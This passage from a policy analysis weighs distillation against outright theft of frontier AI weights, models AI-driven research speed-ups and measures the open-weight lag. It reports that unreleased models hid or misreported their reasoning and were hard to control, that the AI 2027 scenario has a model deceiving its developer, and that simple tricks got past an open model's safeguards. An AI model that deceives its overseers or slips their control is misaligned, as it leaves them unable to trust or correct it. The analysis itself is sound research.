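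China denies the accusations. When US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called the accusations smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry did not answer the specific claims and that the companies are not known to have done so either. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and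 other documents, reports that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output.

Querying also carries less legal risk than theft. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told Fortune that querying a model "is not exporting the model" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). Using fake accounts may still be fraud under US law, but the law is hard to enforce against a company in China.

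### Whose chips write the training data?

CNAS argues that distillation through queries spares Chinese developers' limited compute, because the American company's chips generate the answers. A thief would have to generate those answers on its own chips. A lab short of chips therefore gains a real advantage by querying the model as a customer, and the size of that advantage depends on how much data the lab wants.

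CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The hundred-chip cluster would take four and a half months to a year to generate that many, and would cost $1.4 million to $3.7 million to run. A lab with 10,000 chips would take one to four days. A customer would pay about $4 million to $10 million at $25 per million tokens, and perhaps much less through the shared subscriptions that the US agencies describe. All these figures are too high, because the total includes the labs' own prompts, which are cheaper to process. Even so, a small group would save a good deal of chip time by querying, while a leading Chinese lab would save a few days.

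Such a lab would save much more computing by querying the American model throughout a large reinforcement learning run. Having that model grade a trillion tokens of attempts could save tens of chip-years, but sending that many requests would make the lab easier to detect.

Anthropic is only partly right to argue that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. The lab needs chips to train on the answers, but not many. Training a model of Kimi K3's size on 400 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of Cunningham's estimate for K3's pre-training. The lab also needs a good base model, and making one takes far more chips, though it could use someone else's open-weight model instead.

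Nobody knows how much these campaigns have improved Chinese models. CNAS says that measuring this would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier. It argues that well-run companies would not run such campaigns unless they helped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few million dollars is little to a company that trains frontier models, and even a modest improvement would justify it. CNAS also says that if the tokens were split equally three ways, each share would far exceed the estimated 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek made under 1% of the exchanges, which at Lambert's rate is between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens.

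Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, treat the campaigns as a serious threat but acknowledge that the size of the effect is unclear. Another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a lab's existing training data, and the resulting model doesn't always improve. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was also cautious, writing in a White House memo that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A thief who distilled a stolen model would face the same difficulties but could use the original in the meantime.

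### What a distiller gains from having the weights

A customer sees only the words the model writes. To choose each token, though, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "reduce" 60%, "cut" 30% and "lower" 8%, and then write "reduce". Someone with the weights can train the student on all these probabilities, so it also learns that "cut" was a good alternative. Epoch AI notes that this is what researchers originally meant by distillation.

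Access to the stolen model's probabilities also allows training methods that need less computing power. The stolen model can process existing text, which is about three times as fast as generating new text, and give its probabilities for each next token. For a trillion tokens, this would take about 85 chip-years, or three days on 10,000 chips. The student can also generate its own answers while the stolen model scores every token, which gives the student much more detailed feedback than a single score at the end.

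It is hard to say how much better the resulting student would be. Epoch AI describes the R1 results as distillation from full probabilities, but according to DeepSeek's paper, the company trained the Qwen models on the written examples alone. The scores in the table therefore show how much a student can learn from text, which a customer can buy. Training on the probabilities would give a thief a better student, or an equally good one with less data.

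However, text from a customer's account usually leaves out the model's reasoning. R1 shows its full chain of thought, and the Qwen models learned from it. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, partly to prevent distillation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Claude's reply may differ from the reasoning it originally used. Someone running a stolen copy can read every token of the model's actual reasoning.

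A developer can also cut off customers it suspects of distilling its model, as Anthropic does, or subtly alter the answers it gives them so that they are less useful as training data, as the US agencies advise. The customer might not notice the changes until it had trained on the answers. Neither measure works against a stolen copy. A stolen copy doesn't improve, though, so a thief who wanted a newer model would have to steal that as well. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

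For a lab that can get enough accounts, querying therefore provides much of what it would want from stolen weights, with less risk and fewer chips. The exception is a model that the developer doesn't sell. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner, but it had restricted that model to selected organisations, so most labs hoping to distil it could query only weaker ones. A thief could distil Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI expects leading developers could respond to distillation by keeping their most powerful models for themselves or a few chosen customers, which would protect those models against queries but give rivals a stronger reason to steal the weights.

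## What changes if the stolen model can do AI research?

Stealing an ordinary model saves the thief one training run. Stealing a model that can do AI research could save much more by helping the thief get more out of every chip. If the model planned experiments that needed half the computing time, a lab with 10,000 chips would learn as much as it used to with 20,000. If it also found a way to train models with half the arithmetic, the lab's next training run would achieve what used to take twice as much. These gains would last as long as the lab kept doing research. This is the strongest argument that stolen weights can make up for missing chips. Banerjee uses it to suggest that an unreleased model with a fivefold research speed-up would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader.

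Developers already leave a good deal of research to their models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on how much of its research and development AI completes while people supervise only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. We can't infer from this how much faster the research went, since the other 74% may have held it up.

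### How well do models choose experiments?

The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models plan experiments and learn from the results. It gives each model eight open-ended problems in AI development, which are kept secret so that no model can train on them. In a sample problem that is not part of the test, the model must choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

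The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The model then plans the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard for judging the models.

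Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model with this efficiency would typically reach it in about 17. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. (Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, so its score comes from the other seven.)

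The test shows that a model can beat good researchers at this kind of work, but the work differs from frontier research in ways that matter to a thief. Each run used one chip and did one experiment at a time. A model that is 2.3 times as efficient therefore gets the same result sooner on the same chip, but a lab might not get that result with 2.3 times fewer chips. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, that drop could be chance, and the experts had worked with the scores available.

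The test also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on or having new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. The models have become much faster at matching an expert, but their progress in going beyond one has been slower and steadier. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

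Even if the result carried over fully to frontier research, the developer has the same model and would gain just as much in proportion to its chips. Epoch AI found this problem with most ways of catching up.

### Researchers without enough experiments

A stolen model also supplies labour, since its holder can run thousands of copies that read papers, write code and propose ideas. How much this helps a lab that is short of chips depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If a bakery with one oven hires more bakers, they will waste less of the oven's time, but before long they will be waiting for it. The elasticity in this case is below 1, and output has a ceiling however many bakers are hired. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of the other input.

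A standard formula for this, with labour and compute equally important, is

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, it becomes the square root of compute times labour.

Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the thief has one, and each has one unit of labour from human researchers. A new model then supplies ten units of labour for every unit of compute, so the leader gains 100 units of labour and the thief gains ten. The table shows how the thief's research effort changes and how many times greater the leader's is.

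| Elasticity | Thief's effort after the theft (before = 1) | Leader's advantage if nobody has the model | If only the leader has it | If both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 times | 18 times | 9.9 times |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 9.6 times |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.3 times | 44 times | 9.4 times |

The thief gains from the theft at every elasticity, and gains more when labour easily replaces compute. But once both sides have the model, the leader's advantage in research effort is always close to tenfold, the same as its advantage in chips. Before the model existed, the thief had as many researchers as the leader, which partly made up for having fewer chips. Afterwards, most researchers are AIs running on chips, so the leader has ten times as many of these AI researchers. The theft leaves the thief much better off than if only the leader had the model, but further behind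 in research effort than when people did all the research.

The example also shows why a research speed-up measured at the developer may not carry over to a thief. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same model makes the leader's research ten times as productive but the thief's less than twice as productive, because the thief soon runs out of experiments for its new researchers to do. In Banerjee's hypothetical, the thief gets the full fivefold speed-up, but a lab short of chips probably would not.

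Ten times the effort would speed up progress less than tenfold, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the effort made progress 50% faster, ten times the effort would make it about four times as fast.

The example ignores the chips needed to run the copies, which could otherwise be used for experiments. At the speeds calculated earlier for the example model, one chip can run 2.5 agents. A lab with 10,000 chips could use 1,000 of them to run 2,500 agents and keep 9,000 for experiments. Dean estimated that about 200 people had access to the important research at China's leading AI company in 2024. A lab of this size would probably run short of chips for experiments before it ran short of AI researchers. A gang with 100 chips could run 250 agents but would have no chips left for their experiments.

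The split between the cost of experiments and the cost of AI agents depends on the size of the experiments. In TasteVal, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. Chip time made up at most $100 of that (40 hours at $2.50 an hour), and the rest went on the AI agents, at the prices customers pay. An experiment on a thousand chips might take little more planning than one on a single chip, in which case the agents would be a small part of the cost.

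*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute. Stolen weights immediately raise a thief's capability to the developer's level. But if the thief then gives AI more tasks without adding chips, each task gets less of the AI's time. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency was the tighter limit 80% of the time. A thief short of chips would reach that limit sooner than the developer. Tadepalli models only the compute used to run AI researchers, and the compute needed for experiments would be a further limit.

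### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought far more compute per employee, as expected if compute can easily replace researchers. The resulting estimate of 2.6 suggests that a lab could also use extra researchers to make up for a shortage of chips.

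Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to grow along with the company's largest training runs. Under this assumption, the cost of experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. That suggests companies couldn't replace experiments with researchers, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless unless the lab can also run more experiments.

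Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this means assuming the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn the result could be badly wrong.

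Another approach is to borrow estimates from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, calculates their implications. Under the formula above, with a fixed amount of compute, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit research to twice today's pace, however many AI researchers there were and however clever they were. The limit would be about six times today's pace at 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, and about 32 times at 0.83.

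Forethought finds a limit below ten implausible and thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. It points out that the studies of other industries usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Those studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips.

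Forethought also has a good reply to the idea that experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Over the past decade those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments that the world could run fell a long way. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. This seems to me too strong as a refutation, because

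 the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have hidden the effect.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think the answer depends on how far a lab can trust small experiments. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, but nobody knows how much further this can go. A stolen model would help a lab with few chips a great deal if small experiments are enough, but much less if the lab needs large ones.

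### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines such a theft in detail. The scenario shows how the assumptions fit together, but it is not evidence of what would happen. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies around DeepCent.

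In the scenario AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional US company called OpenBrain has a model in January 2027, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so they estimate that Agent-2 roughly doubles the overall pace. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, but China steals it in February. At that point the Chinese company DeepCent has computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s, half as much as OpenBrain.

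DeepCent's chips are also worse and of several different kinds, which makes them all hard to use efficiently. Agent-2 helps to fix this, and within about a month DeepCent uses its chips almost as well as the American companies use theirs. OpenBrain can't make the same gain, because its chips already run well. The gain is also limited, because a lab that raises its utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles its useful compute but can't keep doubling it.

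OpenBrain, meanwhile, has thousands of copies of Agent-2 doing research, and by March they have helped it build Agent-3. By August DeepCent is two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. DeepCent's AI speeds up research tenfold, and OpenBrain's 25-fold. Two months of OpenBrain's work therefore equal about four years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary human pace.

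The scenario then has two endings. In the first, OpenBrain keeps racing, and DeepCent is three months behind by November. In the second, OpenBrain discovers that its newest model has been deceiving it and shuts the model down. The replacement is safer but speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and DeepCent starts to catch up. The US government responds by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

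DeepCent falls behind mostly because it has less compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a project with half the chips moves at about half the pace, and that a shortage of experiments holds back even OpenBrain. In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but its algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that a spy keeps sending DeepCent OpenBrain's research secrets, including the design of Agent-3, until August. With only the stolen weights, DeepCent would presumably have fallen behind sooner.

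The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its forecasts several times. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI was doubling the coding speed of engineers at the leading companies. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold increase in an April survey, but faster coding speeds up only part of the research.

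Lifland and colleagues still find it reasonable that China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, but they see no sign that its government has merged the country's AI companies, as it does in the scenario. This matters a great deal for the theft because DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute only after the merger. A real Chinese lab acting alone probably has at most a tenth as many chips as a leading American lab.

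The group also revised its forecasting model to account for the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm is useful. This makes very fast progress less likely, which would help a thief. If OpenBrain had needed six months rather than one to turn Agent-2's discoveries into Agent-3, DeepCent would have had the best model in the world for longer.

### When would theft close the gap?

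A thief that gets a stolen model running briefly has the use of a model as good as the developer's. The gap between them then depends on how fast each progresses. If the thief progresses at half the developer's pace, it falls behind by half a month every month. The table shows how long a thief that was six months behind before the theft would take to fall six months behind again, if both progressed at a steady pace.

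| Thief's pace compared with the developer's | Time until it is six months behind again |
|---|---|
| 100% | Never |
| 80% | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 25% | 8 months |
| 10% | Under 7 months |

By this rule, DeepCent would be three months behind in August 2027 and four and a half months behind in November. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it two months behind in August and three in November, so their scenario is a little more favorable to the thief.

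For a lab with a tenth of the developer's chips, theft would therefore mostly delay the widening of the gap. That delay could still be valuable to a government that wanted to use the model for a particular purpose in those months. To keep the gap from widening, the thief would need about as much compute as the developer, or a regular supply of new models and research secrets. Dean puts the most important secrets from a month of research at just 10 kilobytes of text, so they would be easier to steal than the models.

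The gap would keep narrowing only if the thief progressed faster than the developer. This could happen for a while if the thief had been using its chips inefficiently and the stolen model fixed that. It could also happen if the developer slowed down for safety reasons, because of regulation, or because it ran short of money or electricity. If a developer paused without first securing its weights, a thief could steal the model and use the pause to catch up.

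The developer's lead over the thief also depends on whether AI research starts to accelerate by itself. If new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress slows, and it slows for the developer first. The thief still takes longer to reach each new level, but the developer's lead in ability stops growing. If AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each advance brings the next one sooner, and even a lead of a few weeks could become a large difference in ability.

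Estimates of which is more likely are close to even. Tadepalli's simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that such an acceleration would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point models gain on an index of AI capabilities. They put the current figure at about 9% and think it has been rising. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that better research judgement alone would set off such an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small problems with one chip carries over to frontier research.

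## How quickly do stolen weights lose their value?

A stolen model loses value as other models get better and cheaper, but how fast depends on why the thief wanted it. A thief who wanted a better model than anyone can download loses that advantage when an equal open-weight model comes out, which in 2026 has usually taken a few months. A thief who wanted to avoid the cost of training loses the benefit more gradually, as the cost of producing an equal model falls. A thief who wanted to break into computers or make a weapon may lose very little, because the model can still do everything it could on the day of the theft and only better defences make it less useful.

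### The lead over models anyone can download

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

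The lag then grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It still led the open models on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If a new open leader appeared every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 164 days and average 114, or nearly four months. The lag on release day is therefore shorter than the lag on an average day.

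Epoch AI measured the average lag between open-weight and closed models from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in a similar study of 2023 to 2025. This test is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of repeated resamples of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months.

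AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's finding that the next version, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

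It isn't clear whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI's figures suggest they do, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, suggests the opposite. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. At the pace closed models were improving, that lag meant they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

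| Measured by | What was compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on release day | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Raschka | General index, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | General tests of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
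| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the benchmark. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the gap had been narrowing since 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to that gap and jokingly predicted that it would close on the date in the title. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, Dborin found that the average gap had stayed at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

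*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open models catch up in cycles rather than along a single trend. A leading lab jumps ahead with a breakthrough, such as reasoning models, and other labs then work out what it did and close the gap, helped by distillation. The paper counts three such eras so far, and in each new era open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. A thief would therefore gain the most by stealing a model just after a breakthrough, when everyone else is furthest behind.

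### Why the real lag is probably longer

Benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Average scores may also understate how much open models' weaknesses matter to some users. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41% on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text. On a test of professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by enough that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

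Raschka's method also understates how far behind an open model is when its score falls between those of two closed models. If one closed model scores 320 and its successor scores 345, the method assigns the successor's release date to an open model that scores 337, even though the open model hasn't caught up with the successor.

The biggest omission is unreleased models. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and outsiders can't measure how much earlier.

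There are also reasons to think the practical gap is smaller. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They are also cheaper. At list prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who needs only one success could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with steps that V4-Pro completes occasionally, though not with any it can never complete.

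### The falling cost of an equal model

A thief also avoids the cost of training the model, and that cost falls over time. If a cost falls by a steady factor every year, the time it takes to halve is

half-life in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly factor).

A threefold fall per year gives a half-life of 7.6 months, a fourfold fall gives 6 months, and a thirteenfold fall gives 3.2 months. Published estimates span this range, mostly because researchers measured different things.

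| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Half-life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a model to a fixed level, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months | Research cited by RAND |
| Cost of training a GPT-4-level model | 4-fold | 6 months | Ord |
| Price of running a model to get a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same, in a later study | 13-fold | 3.2 months | Roodman and Bye |

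Only the two training estimates show how the saving from theft changes over time. By RAND's figure, the compute needed to train a model equal to the example model would fall from 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to about 8.5 × 10^25 after a year, so a state with 100,000 chips could train one in 24 days instead of 69. Ord's figure is higher, possibly because it measures cost, which also falls as chips get cheaper.

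The other two estimates are about the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles a large set of prices for running benchmarks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In one of its examples, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

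Prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 75-fold a year at first, halving in under two months, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* adds that price cuts due to competition will stop once prices get close to costs, whereas technical progress could continue for longer. Prices can also rise. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output in August 2026.

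These price falls mostly make the alternatives to a stolen model cheaper. A thief running the example model on H100s pays about $9.30 per million tokens. If the cost of equally good answers fell thirteenfold in a year, a newer and smaller model could produce them for about 70 cents per million tokens, and a thief who could get such a model would do better to use it instead of the stolen one.

The falling amount of compute needed for training also reduces the time that theft saves. With today's methods, a lab with 10,000 chips would need 1.9 years to train the example model. If the compute required halves every eight months, the lab would finish sooner, about 19 months from now, by waiting eight months before it starts. A group with 100 chips would need 190 years if it started today, but only six if it waited five years and then trained for one. Both estimates assume that the better methods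 become public and that the trend lasts. Theft would then save the group about six years rather than 190, and in practice only the months until an equally capable open-weight model comes out.

### The ability to do harm

Once an open-weight model matches a stolen one, the thief loses their advantage, but the stolen model can still do harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords. GLM-5.3 could build these attacks even though it was months behind the best closed models at the time.

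Mozilla can close those particular flaws by releasing updates faster. The model can still find others, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on how fast defenders improve. In software they can improve quite fast, at least where somebody installs the updates. In biology, a vaccine takes months at best, and people who know how to make a dangerous virus won't lose that knowledge when a better AI model comes out. Help with a known weapon would therefore keep its value to a thief for much longer than help with hacking.

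The open-weight lag gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which they can use the best closed models before everybody has similar ones without the safeguards. Anthropic used this window deliberately in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their head start.

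That period ended in August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, report that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but probably doesn't equal it, since the six-to-seven-month lag measured by Epoch AI would put GLM-5.3 level with the frontier models of January or February.

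Four months was long enough to find thousands of flaws, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June that progress in open models made the debate about holding back Mythos moot. A thief who stole such a model on the day it was announced would deprive defenders of most of that time, at least those the thief targeted. The theft would do the most damage in the first months, when defenders had fixed the fewest flaws.

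### From a lag to months of advantage

The thief's advantage over people who download open-weight models lasts for

months of advantage = months stolen before release + open-weight lag − months to get the model running.

Suppose a thief copies a model on the day its developer releases it, downloadable models lag four months behind it, and getting the copy running takes a month. The thief then has three months with a better model than anyone can download. If the theft happens two months after release, the thief has only one month.

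| When the thief copies the model | 4-month lag, 1 month to set up | 7-month lag, 1 month to set up | 4-month lag, 3 months to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before release | 9 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| On release day | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 2 months after release | 1 month | 4 months | None |
| 4 months after release | None | 2 months | None |

The seven-month column uses the longest lag measured for hacking. The last column is for a thief with unfamiliar chips, such as Huawei's, who may need a few months to adapt the software. Such a thief gains almost nothing from stealing a model on release day unless the lag is longer than average.

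Recent releases show how much a thief's advantage depends on luck. According to Raschka's figures, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. On 4 November, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 and matched Fable 5.1. A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on release day and took a month to set it up would have had an advantage for about one month. A thief who did the same with Fable 5 would have had up to four months, or less if another open model overtook it before Kimi did.

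How much a thief can do in three months depends on how many chips they have. At 10% utilisation, the hundred-chip cluster would generate about 100 billion tokens, at a cost of about $900,000. That is enough for nearly a hundred projects the size of Mythos Preview's attack on weakened AES. A lab with 10,000 chips would generate about 10 trillion tokens in the same period. The hundred-chip cluster would take 25 years to generate that many, and the model would be out of date long before then. A short lag therefore protects most against thieves who have few chips but need many tokens.

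### Models that nobody outside has seen

The most valuable models to steal are the ones that developers have not yet released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some of the discussion was about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' abilities are public knowledge. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

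If a thief stole such a model six months before its release, the advantage would last nine months instead of three. It would begin after a month of setup, and for the first five months only the thief and the developer would have the model. The six-month figure is an assumption, since Mills's sources did not say how many months ahead the internal models were.

A developer might also never release the model. Open-weight developers would then have to reach its level without querying or studying it as customers, which could easily take longer than ten months. So keeping a model internal for safety reasons makes it more valuable to steal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

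Unreleased models would be harder to use, however, because the thief couldn't check the copy's answers against the original's. Setting one up might take two or three months instead of one. The thief would also inherit the developer's safety problems. Mills's sources said the most advanced models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. A thief with fewer safety researchers than Anthropic would probably be worse at controlling such a model. An intelligence agency might hesitate to run one on its own networks, though a more reckless thief might not.

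### Stealing again

A thief who can steal only once gets a few months of advantage. A thief who can keep stealing gets a new supply each time the old one runs out:

share of time ahead = months of advantage per theft ÷ months between thefts.

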